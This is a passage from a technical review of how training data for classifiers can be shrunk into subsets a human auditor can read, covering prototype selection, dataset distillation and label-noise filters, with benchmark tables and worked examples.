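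After the first 458 of the 3,372 prototypes, each new one covered only its own image. The algorithm still adds an isolated image when $\lambda$ is below 1, because covering it gains 1 and the penalty for adding a prototype is $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ above 1, it would have stopped before adding these 2,914 images. But Bien and Tibshirani found that test error kept falling as they lowered $\lambda$ and let more of them in, so the classifier's best accuracy depended on many isolated images.

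At a minute each, the full set of prototypes would take 56 hours to read, and the first 458 would take under eight. Bien and Tibshirani print the first 88, which would take an hour and a half, and list how many training images each one newly covered and how many it covered wrongly. These 88 are informative and include, for example, 7s with and without a serif and many more 0s than 1s. Bien and Tibshirani also compared about 100 prototypes with cluster averages, and the prototypes were sharper and more varied because each was a single original image.

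The 88 images don't fully represent the classifier that made 2.49% errors. They show the common ways of writing each digit but leave out the isolated images that account for the last gains in accuracy. The selection also avoids 7s that look like 1s, although an auditor might particularly want to see how the classifier handles them.

### Comparing methods across data sets

Finding out which kind of reduction works best takes more than one data set. In *Prototype Selection for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, García, Derrac and colleagues (2012) ran 42 selection methods on 58 data sets, each with at most 20,000 examples. They sorted the methods into condensation, which removes redundant examples, noise filtering, and hybrids that do both.

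No condensation method was more accurate than the nearest-neighbour rule with all the data. Noise filters often were more accurate, but they removed few examples. Two hybrids, RMHC and SSMA, gave the best compromises between size and accuracy. Both are slow because they repeatedly alter a candidate subset and test it against the whole training set, and García and colleagues warn that they could become too slow to use on larger datasets.

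DROP3 is a hybrid that is easier to follow. Wilson and Martinez (2000), in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, describe it as a procedure for deleting examples in a careful order. With three neighbours, it works as follows:

1. Delete every example that its three nearest neighbours would misclassify.
2. Sort the remaining examples by their distance to the nearest example of another class, farthest first.
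3. Take the next example, $P$, and find its associates, which are the examples that have $P$ among their three nearest stored neighbours. Include associates that the procedure has already deleted.
4. Count how many associates the stored examples classify correctly with $P$, and how many without it, when the next nearest neighbour takes its place. Delete $P$ if the second count is at least as high as the first.
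5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

The noise filter runs first because one wrong label inside a cluster makes the examples around it look like boundary examples, which would disrupt the order of deletion. The procedure counts deleted associates so that it doesn't remove entire clusters, since the deleted members still need neighbours with the correct label.

On the line with the error, DROP3's first step deletes only the example at 2.4. DROP3 then deletes 1 and 10, which are farthest from the opposite class, because every example still has a correct majority without them. It keeps 2 because, without it, the three nearest stored neighbours of the example at 3 would be 4, 7 and 8, a majority of the opposite class. It keeps the others for the same reason, so it stores 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9. This is more than the two prototypes from the ball method, because a vote of three requires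 at least two nearby examples of the right class.

Wilson and Martinez tested DROP3 and other methods on 31 small data sets, first with the original labels and then with 10% of the training labels made wrong. The table gives averages over all the data sets, and the last column converts the share of examples kept with the original labels into a count. Explore is a search method that penalises both stored examples and mistakes, then tries 1,000 random changes to the subset.

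| Method | Kept | Accuracy | Kept, 10% wrong labels | Accuracy, 10% wrong labels | Left from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 82.1% | 100% | 78.9% | 10,000 |
| Wilson's noise filter | 83.3% | 81.0% | 74.9% | 80.2% | 8,334 |
| Hart's condensation | 26.7% | 76.5% | 38.3% | 68.1% | 2,669 |
| DROP3 | 14.3% | 81.1% | 11.5% | 80.0% | 1,431 |
| Explore | 2.0% | 79.2% | 2.0% | 78.0% | 201 |

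Only Explore would reduce 10,000 examples enough to fit a review budget of 500, and it loses about three points of accuracy. DROP3 loses only one point, but the examples it keeps would take about 24 hours to read at a minute each. Wrong labels enlarged the condensed set, as they did on the line, but shrank the set DROP3 kept.

The average also hides large differences between data sets. On a data set of 768 diabetes records, DROP3 kept about 117 of the 691 records used for training in each run, and accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.0%. On 208 sonar recordings, it kept about 50 of 187, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 78.0%. These subsets are easy to read, but a determined reviewer could also have read the full data sets. Results on such small data sets are weak evidence that the same methods would produce readable subsets from a million examples.

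On the diabetes data, Explore kept only two of the 691 training records (0.29%), yet those two predicted new cases with 75.3% accuracy, better than the full set. Two records are enough because a very simple rule does as well as the full data on this task. A person can read both in a minute but learns almost nothing from them about the range of patients, which labels are wrong or whether any group is missing.

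The usual score for the trade-off between accuracy and subset size does not suit a human reviewer either. García and colleagues multiply accuracy by the share of examples removed. If two methods are equally accurate on a million examples and one leaves 20,000 and the other 500, their scores differ by only about 2%, but the larger set takes 40 times as long to read.

García and colleagues give one case in which a hybrid produced a clearly readable set. On an artificial data set of 5,300 points in the plane, SSMA removed about 98% of the examples, and the classifier was still more accurate than with the full data. The remaining hundred or so points seemed to be just those needed to mark out the two classes. For larger data sets, they divided the training data into parts of about 10,000 examples, ran the selection on each part and joined the results. This made slow methods usable, but the final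 set can grow with the data. A method that keeps 2% of each part would return 20,000 examples from a million, even if a few hundred would have been enough.

### Text and trained networks

These experiments used the nearest-neighbour rule on tables of measurements. Text classifiers are now usually transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Developers first train them on large amounts of text and then fine-tune them on labelled examples. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *CTDGSI*, tested whether instance selection could reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning without making the classifier worse. They compared 13 selection methods and seven transformers on data sets of 5,000 to 860,424 documents.

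The selection methods compared documents by their words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Each transformer was then trained on the selected documents. Accuracy was measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

The methods' average reductions ranged from 15.6% to 91.1%. No method shrank the training set, maintained accuracy and saved time on every data set. The three best kept accuracy while saving time on 12 of 19 data sets. The seven weakest, which included DROP3 and Wilson's noise filter, gave significantly worse classifiers in 116 of 133 comparisons. Hart's condensation was the best older method overall, although DROP3 had done better in the earlier tests. A good subset for the nearest-neighbour rule is therefore not necessarily good for a network. This may be because a network learns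 the boundary between classes from the difficult examples near it, and DROP3's noise filter deletes many of those.

Cunha and colleagues then designed their own method, biO-IS, which trains a simple classifier on the documents. Documents that the classifier labels correctly with high confidence are probably redundant, and those it labels wrongly with high confidence are probably mislabeled. biO-IS then removes documents at random, giving both kinds a higher chance of removal. On 22 data sets, it removed 40.1% of the training documents on average with no significant loss of accuracy. It also removed up to 66.6% of the wrong labels that the researchers had planted.

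This is useful for saving computing time, since fine-tuning one of the transformers on the largest data set took 80 hours on a graphics processor. It does little for a reader:

| Training documents | Left after removing 40.1% | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 (smallest data set) | about 2,700 | 45 hours |
| 688,000 (largest data set) | about 412,000 | 6,900 hours |

In these tests, the subsets that preserved a transformer's accuracy were too large to read with care. The smallest data set had 4,500 documents, and biO-IS would keep 1,800 of them even at its highest reduction on any data set, about 60%. The method with the 91.1% average reduction would keep about 400, which a reviewer could manage, but it was one of the seven weakest methods.

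### Whether two runs select the same examples

An auditor also needs to know whether another run would have selected the same examples. Eckert, Ceyhan and Schenck (2026), in *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis*, measured this on 15 data sets of 150 to 6,430 examples. They divided each data set into ten parts and left out one part at a time, which gave ten overlapping training sets. They then ran each selection method on all ten and compared the selected sets $A$ and $B$ in pairs by their Jaccard similarity:

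$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score $J$ is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two sets of equal size share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so a score of 0.080 means two selections of 500 share about 74 examples.

Larger subsets overlap more by chance, which complicates the comparison. Each training set contains 90% of the data, and any two have 80% of the data in common. If a method picked a fraction $r$ of each training set at random, the expected similarity would be about $0.8r/(1.8-0.8r)$. The table lists the scores that Eckert and colleagues measured beside this rough baseline, calculated from the average fraction each method kept.

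| Method | Share kept | Measured similarity | Random baseline | Shared by two sets of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological selection (TPS) | 22.6% | 0.225 | 0.11 | 184 |
| Hart's condensation | 22.6% | 0.170 | 0.11 | 145 |
| DROP3 | 10.5% | 0.080 | 0.05 | 74 |
| SPOTGreedy | 8.2% | 0.076 | 0.04 | 71 |
| Condensation, then noise filter | 8.3% | 0.057 | 0.04 | 54 |

DROP3's selections overlapped only a little more than random ones. TPS had the highest similarity of all the methods, but part of its lead over DROP3 comes from keeping twice as many examples. TPS also had higher similarity than condensation, which kept the same share of examples. Eckert and colleagues attribute the instability of methods such as DROP3 to chains of local decisions, in which one early change alters later ones. Some of the variation may also come from the experiment, which retuned each method's settings for every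 training set.

TPS uses persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points by gradually increasing the distance at which points count as connected. As the distance grows, points merge into clusters and clusters merge into larger ones. For each class, TPS takes the class's examples and their nearest neighbours from other classes, chooses one of the distances at which merges occur, and keeps the class's examples that belong to a cluster at that distance. It then repeats the procedure on the kept examples alone to get the final set.

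Under this rule, TPS keeps examples with close neighbours and drops isolated ones, because an example joins its first cluster when the connecting distance reaches its nearest neighbour. This is a drawback for auditors, since TPS is likely to keep near-duplicates and drop rare cases with nothing similar nearby.

TPS's stability also came with lower accuracy. Eckert and colleagues scored classifiers by the geometric mean of their accuracy on each class, which falls sharply if a classifier does badly on any class. With the nearest-neighbour rule, the score fell by 5.8 points under TPS, 2.7 under DROP3 and 0.3 under SPOTGreedy, which selects a fixed number of prototypes for each class. SPOTGreedy could select at most 50 per class in the experiment, so the largest data set, with six classes and nearly 5,800 training examples, was reduced to 300 or fewer. This is the best evidence in these benchmarks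 that a set within the review budget can match the full data, at least on tables of modest size. However, SPOTGreedy's selections were among the least stable.

Instability matters because an audit is supposed to produce evidence that others can check. If one reviewer finds an illegal image among 500 selected examples, a second reviewer who starts from a slightly different copy of the data may get a set without it. If the developer fixes the data and runs the selection again, most of the examples will be new, so a problem could disappear from the set without having been solved. A developer could even repeat the selection until the result looked clean.

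Low overlap matters more for some defects than for others. The Jaccard score counts only identical examples, but two sets with no examples in common can still produce the same classifier, as the pairs {1, 10} and {4, 7} did on the line. A reviewer looking for a pattern, such as waterbirds nearly always appearing on water, may see it equally well in different photographs, but one looking for a particular private document needs that document to be in the set.

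Reading several selections would reduce the risk, but it takes much longer. Two DROP3 selections of 500 with a similarity of 0.080 contain about 926 different examples, so the second takes nearly as long to read as the first. A precaution that requires less reading is to run the selection many times, record how often each example appears, and tell the reviewer which ones are there by luck.

### Prototypes for tree ensembles

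A random forest is a classifier made of many decision trees, each of which sends an example through a series of questions to a final group, called a leaf. The forest combines the trees' predictions. It offers a natural measure of similarity, because two examples that often reach the same leaf are alike from the forest's point of view. With $t$ trees, the distance is

$$d(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of trees in which } x_1 \text{ and } x_2 \text{ reach the same leaf}}{t}$$

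In 2020, Tan and colleagues introduced a method for selecting prototypes based on this distance. *A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) extended this method to choose the number of prototypes automatically. It repeatedly adds the training example that most reduces the total distance from each example to the nearest prototype of its class, and stops when two consecutive additions give nearly the same improvement.

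For each of six data sets, A-PETE chose between 5 and 23 prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski then gave each test example the class of its nearest prototype and compared the accuracy with that of the forest. The two accuracies were within two percentage points of each other on five of the six data sets. On the task of telling handwritten 4s from 9s, for example, 19 prototypes reached 97% accuracy and the forest of 1,000 trees reached 99%.

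On the sixth data set, Compass, 23 prototypes reached only 32%, compared with the forest's 66%. Karolczak and Stefanowski had prepared these data with a fairness toolkit because some features could be discriminatory, which would also give an auditor particular reason to use the prototypes.

Two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different examples, so similar accuracy does not prove that the prototypes behave like the forest. In *Alike Parts*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) measured the agreement between the nearest-prototype classifier and the forest on test examples. The table shows this agreement for A-PETE and for G-KM, which selects a fixed number of prototypes per class. The last column gives the best result from three simple models (naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree) trained to imitate the forest.

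| Data set | A-PETE | G-KM | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 78.7% | 93.2% | 83.3% |
| Australian rain | 93.0% | 95.6% | 93.2% |
| Breast cancer | 100% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Diabetes | 90.3% | 90.9% | 89.0% |
| Passenger satisfaction | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.3% |
| Wine quality | 76.0% | 79.8% | 70.5% |

G-KM imitated the forest better than the simple models did on every data set, though these scores are somewhat optimistic because they are the best from an extensive search over settings. On wine quality, it disagreed with the forest on a fifth of the test examples. Even where the scores are higher, the failures could be concentrated in one group, as in the bird example. None of the benchmarks in this section measures worst-group accuracy.

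The distance here comes from the model under audit, which avoids one weakness of judging images by an embedding trained on other data. But each prototype is labelled with the forest's prediction, which may differ from the label in the training data. The predicted label is suitable for studying the forest's behaviour, but a reviewer looking for mistakes in the data needs to see the training label as well.

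A reader may also be unable to tell why an example and its prototype are similar, as with the ducks that might have matched because of the pond. Karolczak and Stefanowski estimate how much each feature contributed to the forest's prediction for the example and for the prototype, then highlight the features that mattered to both. For one patient in the diabetes data, the original A-PETE selection resulted in only glucose being highlighted. When they changed the selection to favour prototypes that rely on different features, the patient got another prototype, and age and family history of diabetes were highlighted as well as glucose. Across the six data sets, this change tended to increase agreement with the forest, but the evidence was weak ($p \approx 0.068$), and in one case agreement fell from 78.7% to 61.1%. They have not yet tested whether the highlighting helps people understand the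 forest's predictions.

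## Experiments with synthetic condensed training sets

Dataset distillation computes new training examples, whereas selection methods can only keep existing ones. It optimises a few synthetic examples so that a network trained on them performs like one trained on the full data. The resulting sets can be very small, but they are useful for review only if a person can learn something from looking at them. In this section, faithfulness means the newly trained network's accuracy on new images, except in one experiment that measured agreement.

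### Gradient matching step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced distillation in 2018. Their method trained a network on the synthetic images, measured its loss on the real data, and traced the effect of each pixel back through every training step, which took a lot of time and memory. In *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* (2020), Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen proposed a method that needed less time and memory. Their method is unrelated to Hart's condensation, which keeps real examples.

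A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Two training sets that give the same gradient at every step therefore produce the same network. Gradient matching uses this fact as follows:

1. Choose a number of images per class. Start each one from random noise or a real photograph, and fix its label.
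2. Give a small network random weights.
3. For one class at a time, compute the gradient from a batch of real images and the gradient from the synthetic images.
4. Adjust the pixels of the synthetic images to bring the two gradients closer together.
5. After doing this for every class, train the network briefly on the synthetic images, so that the next comparison happens at a later stage of learning.
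6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then return to step 2 with new random weights.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with 1,000 sets of starting weights so that the images would not depend on any one of them. In symbols, the method looks for the synthetic set $S$ that solves

$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L_R(\theta_t)\big)\right]$$

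Here $\theta_t$ stands for the network's weights after $t$ rounds, $L_S$ and $L_R$ are the losses on the synthetic and real data, and the expectation averages over the random starting weights $\theta_0$. The distance $D$ compares the directions of the two gradients. It takes 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them for each unit in the network and sums the results.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $y$ as $wx$, and its loss is the squared error. The real data are two examples, $(x, y) = (1, 3)$ and $(7, 1)$, and their average gradient is $50w - 10$. The single synthetic example $(5, 1)$ has the gradient $2 \cdot 5\,(5w - 1)$, which is also $50w - 10$. Training on it therefore gives exactly the same model as training on both real examples, whatever the starting weight.

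The synthetic example can perfectly replace the two originals in training, but it is a poor substitute when someone needs to read the data. It looks like neither original, and nobody could work back to them from it, because many other pairs have the same average gradient. If the 3 had been a typing error, it would have affected the synthetic example, but a reader would have seen no sign of it.

Zhao and Bilen's *Dataset Condensation With Distribution Matching* (2023) describes distribution matching, which adjusts the synthetic images until their average features in randomly initialised networks match those of the real images. Trajectory matching adjusts them until training a network on them briefly produces about the same weights as training it for longer on the real data.

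### Accuracy with 1, 10 and 50 images per class

The usual test is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes and trucks. In *Beyond Random*, Li, Gou and colleagues (2025) returned to the original idea of tracing each pixel's effect back through training, but only through a selected stretch of steps. In *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the synthetic images' estimated effect on the network's final weights to that of the real data. The table gives test accuracy for small networks with three convolutional layers.

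| Training set | 1 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| Gradient matching (2020) | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Trajectory matching (2022) | 46.2% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 54.4% | 72.4% | 78.7% |
| Tan and colleagues (2026) | 49.9% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| All 50,000 images | 84.8% | 84.8% | 84.8% |

With 50 images per class, the set has 500 images, which fits the review budget and is 1% of the original data. The best accuracy is about six percentage points below that from training on all the data, which means 40% more mistakes. *Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) also reports 78.1% at this size, so three recent methods are within a percentage point of one another.

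The sets grow with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Li and colleagues reached 55.9% accuracy with 50 images per class, compared with 56.2% on the full data. Reviewing those 5,000 images at a minute each would take 83 hours. On ImageNet, one image per class makes 1,000 images. Their small network reached 14.7% when trained on those, compared with 33.8% on the full data.

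### Training a different network

An auditor usually wants to understand a particular network, which may be much larger than the one used for distillation. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their images could train other kinds of network by distilling MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to one image per class. Images made with the small convolutional network trained the same kind of network to 91.7% accuracy, a larger network called ResNet to 90.0%, and a simple network without convolutions to 69.6%. Images made with that simple network trained VGG, another large network, to only 53.2%.

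Distilled images transfer less well between kinds of network when they are photographs than when they are digits. Tan and colleagues distilled 50 images per class from CIFAR-100 and trained five kinds of network on them. Accuracy ranged from 45.4% to 57.4% and was highest for the kind of network used to produce the images. These accuracies were still higher than those achieved with the real images they selected for comparison.

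Distilling with the larger network from the start may not help. In *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) ran an improved form of trajectory matching on ResNet-18 for 10,000 steps, and neither the matching loss nor the accuracy changed much. The methods that work best on small networks may therefore be unable to produce a condensed set for the network an auditor cares about.

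### Information in the labels

A training example's label is usually a single class. A soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 70% truck, 20% car and small amounts for the rest, and normally comes from a network trained on the full data. Many distillation methods use soft labels, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from the images.

*A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) tests the effect of labels separately by using unaltered real images. A network trained on ten random images per class from TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, reached 7.3% accuracy with ordinary labels. With images chosen the same way, accuracy was 27.2% using soft labels from one trained network and 30.1% using soft labels from several.

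Dey and colleagues compared SRe2L, RDED and EL2N on ImageNet, with 50 images per class and a ResNet-18. SRe2L generates synthetic images from a trained network. RDED cuts out the parts of real photographs that a trained network recognises most confidently and joins several into one image. EL2N selects whole real photographs by how difficult they are for a network to classify during training. For the results in the last column, the network was trained with a new soft label for every altered copy of an image.

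| Training set | Ordinary labels | One soft label per image | Many soft labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 9.8% | 27.6% | 52.6% |
| RDED | 38.5% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Random real images | 28.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| EL2N, best difficulty | 38.1% | 48.8% | 59.2% |

Training on all of ImageNet with the same amount of computation gave 62.5% accuracy. With many soft labels, random photographs came within 4.4 points of that and beat both distillation methods. With ordinary labels, SRe2L did much worse than random photographs, so its images contributed little by themselves.

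A condensed set can therefore be faithful even if a reviewer can't tell why from the pictures. An ImageNet soft label has 1,000 probabilities, so 500 images would come with 500,000 numbers even with only one label each. A person couldn't read them all, but could read the two or three largest probabilities beside each picture, which might reveal some of the network's confusions. The recent CIFAR results also depend on soft labels, though less heavily. Tan and colleagues optimised the labels together with the images, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 57.4%, compared with 55.0% for their best version without learned labels.

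### What people can see in the images

Zhao and colleagues thought their images were interpretable and looked like prototypes of each class. They based this on 40 images, one for each class in four datasets, three of which show only digits or clothes. Later methods are more accurate, but their images are no easier to interpret. Tan and colleagues found that their images first became more realistic and then noisier during optimisation, and concluded that realism and accuracy do not necessarily increase together.

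In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined distilled CIFAR-10 images from four methods. Networks trained on real photographs recognised the classes of most of these images, so the images contain general information about the classes. But some had pixel values outside the 0 to 1 range of real images. When they limited the values to this range in images from one method, the accuracy of a network trained on those images fell from 58% to 44%. A screen cannot display values outside its range, so a reviewer may be seeing the less informative version.

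In some cases, adding between 2 and 50 real photographs to ten distilled images per class lowered the trained network's accuracy. An auditor therefore can't test a distilled set by adding suspicious real examples and seeing what changes, because they may disturb training for reasons unrelated to what made them suspicious.

Yang and colleagues then asked which part of the original training the distilled images had captured. They compared networks trained on distilled images with networks of similar accuracy that had trained either on a small random subset of the real data or on all of it but stopped early. The first group's predictions agreed more with those of the networks that stopped early. In a separate test, a network training on real data stopped getting better at recognising distilled images after about 150 of 300 steps but kept improving on real ones.

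This is a serious limitation for an audit. Li and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that networks tend to learn simple patterns first and finer ones later. A set that captures mainly the early stage of training is likely to show common, simple patterns and leave out what the network learned later about unusual cases.

Individual distilled images still have a meaning that people can recover. Yang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a network's predictions on other images. One distilled image of a car mainly affected predictions for yellow cars, and another affected predictions for cars in parking lots. However, the researchers learned this by looking at the real photographs each distilled image influenced, so a reviewer would need access to the original data and would spend the time looking at real examples.

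### Biased data and biased synthetic images

If distillation favours simple patterns, it should also favour simple spurious features, such as colour. Two studies from 2024 tested this by adding such a feature to the training data and measuring accuracy on test data where the feature no longer predicts the label.

Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, gave each MNIST digit its own colour in a chosen share of the training images, then distilled the set to 50 images per class. The columns show the share of training images with the matching colour.

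| Training set | 0% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 99.5% | 98.5% | 95.2% | 8.9% |
| Gradient matching | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient matching with altered copies | 98.1% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 1.4% |
| Distribution matching | 97.4% | 74.2% | 12.9% | 6.5% |

When 95% of the colours matched, a network trained on all the images still learned the shapes from the remaining 5% and lost only four points. A network trained on images condensed by distribution matching lost 84. Cui, Wang and colleagues (*Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, 2024) found the same effect at ten images per class, where three distillation methods each lost more than 50 points. They also found that distillation amplified the bias when the spurious feature was the background, such as a bamboo forest behind T-shirts.

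According to Cui and colleagues, distribution matching is especially vulnerable to bias because it copies the average features of each class. If 95% of the zeros are red, the average is close to a red zero. But part of the loss in accuracy comes from using so few examples. In their experiments with 5% bias-conflicting digits, 500 random real images gave 27.2% accuracy, little better than the 23.8% from distribution matching. Coresets of real examples also have problems with bias.

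Distillation does not amplify every spurious feature. Both studies also gave each class of CIFAR-10 its own kind of distortion, such as snow or blur. When 95% of the images had their class's distortion in Lu and colleagues' version, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 37.3% with the full data but only from 52.3% to 38.2% with data distilled by distribution matching. The smaller drop partly reflects a lower starting point. Cui and colleagues suggest that distillation blends many images, so noise cancels out. The blending also makes the synthetic images blurry, so a reviewer might not notice that blur was a spurious feature in the original data.

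Colour, by contrast, is easy to see. When Lu and colleagues synthesised digits from fully biased data, each digit had its own colour, while those from unbiased data had mixed colours. Amplification may therefore help a reviewer notice a spurious feature, but it gives the wrong impression of how much the feature matters. The 100 digits that Cui and colleagues produced by distribution matching included no bias-conflicting examples, although 5% of the original data were bias-conflicting. A reviewer could not tell from them whether the colours matched the digits in 95% or 100% of the original data. The network trained on the full data gets 95.2% of the test digits right in the first case and 8.9% in the second.

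A random sample of 500 real digits would show both the pattern and about 25 exceptions to it, which makes it more useful for judging the original classifier.

### Correcting the bias

Cui and colleagues' correction gives unusual images more weight during distillation. It first runs every training image through a network trained to pick up the spurious feature, so that images sharing the feature lie close together. It then estimates how crowded the surroundings of each image are:

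$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_i)\rVert\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$, and $K$ is a bell-shaped function that is large for nearby images and small for distant ones. The method weights each image based on $1/\hat f(x)$, so a rare green zero counts more than a common red one. It needs no labels for the spurious feature. The table shows its effect on distribution matching with 50 images per class.

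| Dataset | Bias-conflicting examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 5% | 23.8% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | 1% | 22.6% | 75.4% |
| Clothes on backgrounds | 5% | 44.6% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 5% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| Faces, young or old | 0.5% | 63.9% | 65.6% |

The gains are large for the coloured digits and small for the photographs of faces, which are the most realistic case. In those photographs, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. Correcting the bias after distillation worked less well. A leading method for training on biased data raised accuracy on the distilled digits from 23.8% to only 53.7%, probably because the distilled set no longer contained the exceptions that such a method learns from.

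The correction makes the synthetic set less useful for an audit. It adds digits of many colours, so a reviewer would no longer see that nearly all the original zeros were red. The corrected set trains a fairer network but represents the original data less accurately. A developer who uses the correction should therefore also give reviewers the weights, since a group of images with very low weights is a sign of a pattern that the method has removed.

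### Synthetic or real examples

The main argument for synthetic examples is that a classifier needs few of them. On CIFAR-10, training on ten distilled images gave 54.4% accuracy, while training on 500 random real ones gave 43.4%. Synthetic images may also be useful when a developer can't show the originals to outsiders. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Large-Scale Datasets Directly with Minimal Information Loss*, list privacy among the uses of distillation. But a reviewer who sees only synthetic images can't tell whether the original training data wrongly included private photographs.

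A distilled image has no source to trace, unlike a real photograph, and editing it does not change the original classifier's training data.

Synthetic examples also lose much of their size advantage on large datasets. In Dey and colleagues' ImageNet tests with ordinary labels, photographs selected by EL2N did about as well as RDED's composites with 50 images per class and better with 100, reaching 47.2% accuracy against 44.4%. Both sets are far too large for a person to review, but each photograph is complete and can be traced to its source.

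Some recent methods are returning to images closer to real ones. Shang and colleagues found that soft labels helped mainly while distilled images still resembled the photographs they started from, and that the labels could do harm later. Their method starts from RDED's selected pieces and optimises the synthetic images to stay close to the real data. It reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet with soft labels and ten images per class. A developer could record which photograph each piece came from, which would restore part of the link to a source. But the pieces would still be those a network recognises most easily, so mislabelled and unusual photographs would tend to be missing.

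For a task with few classes, a reviewer could start with a quick look at distilled images. If ten distilled images show every zero in red, the next step is to count the colours in the real data, because the synthetic set cannot show how many exceptions there are.

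## Experiments with noise filters: errors removed and rare cases lost

Noise filtering deletes examples whose labels look wrong. The examples it keeps are real, unlike those produced by distillation. However, a correct label can look wrong if the example is unusual, and unusual examples are often what an auditor most needs to see. A filter's precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, and its recall is the share of all wrong labels that it flags. In this section, faithfulness means how accurately a network trained without the deleted examples classifies new ones.

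### Wilson's editing rule

*Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) proposed the filter that DROP3 later adopted as its first step. The filter compares every example's label with the majority label of its three nearest neighbours, then deletes all the examples that differ. A new input then gets the label of the nearest remaining example. On the line with one mislabelled point, the filter deletes only that point. But it would also delete a correctly labelled example in the same position, because it only counts labels. The table shows the votes for a small group whose neighbours outside the group all belong to a different class.

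| Isolated group | Votes for each member's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One mislabelled example | 0 of 3 | deleted |
| One genuine example | 0 of 3 | deleted |
| Two genuine examples | 1 of 3 | deleted |
| Three genuine examples | 2 of 3 | kept |
| Three near-duplicates with the same wrong label | 2 of 3 | kept |

A group needs at least three members to survive, or four if the rule used five neighbours. The rule therefore deletes the rarest genuine cases and keeps any mistake that annotators made three times on similar examples.

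Collecting more data does not always help. Suppose that in some region 90% of the examples belong to class A and 10% genuinely belong to class B, thoroughly mixed together. A B example survives only if at least two of its three neighbours are also B, which has a probability of 0.028. An A example survives with a probability of 0.972. The share of B among the survivors is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.028}{0.1 \times 0.028 + 0.9 \times 0.972} \approx 0.3\%$$

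This improves prediction. In that region, the nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies 18% of cases with the full data and 10.3% after editing, and the lowest possible error rate is 10%. Wilson calculated a similar benefit for two overlapping bell curves, where editing brought the error to within about 10% of the lowest possible. But a reviewer reading the edited set would conclude that class B hardly ever occurs in the region.

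### Confident learning

Newer filters replace the neighbours' vote with the predictions of a trained model. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method that also estimates how many labels are wrong:

1. Divide the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict class probabilities for the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
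2. For each class, average the probability that the models give to that class on the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as probably belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out of the count.
4. Make a table of given labels against probable labels, and scale each row up to the full number of examples with that label. The cells where the two labels differ estimate the number of errors.
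5. Rank the examples by the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable other label. Flag as many of the lowest-ranked examples as there are estimated errors.

In symbols, the threshold for class $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j; x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$ and $\hat p(j;x)$ is the predicted probability that $x$ belongs to class $j$. The thresholds allow for models that are more confident about some classes than others.

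Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. An image labelled "fox" with a 0.9 probability of being a dog counts as a probable dog. One with probabilities of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for fox reaches neither threshold, so it doesn't enter the count. The table continues the example with invented numbers.

| Given label | Probably dog | Probably fox | Not counted | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
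| Dog (200 images) | 144 | 16 | 40 | 20 |
| Fox (100 images) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25 |

Of the 160 images labelled "dog" that entered the count, 16 (10%) are probably foxes. Applying that rate to all 200 images labelled "dog" gives an estimate of 20 errors. The same calculation gives 25 errors among the images labelled "fox", so the method flags the 45 lowest-ranked images.

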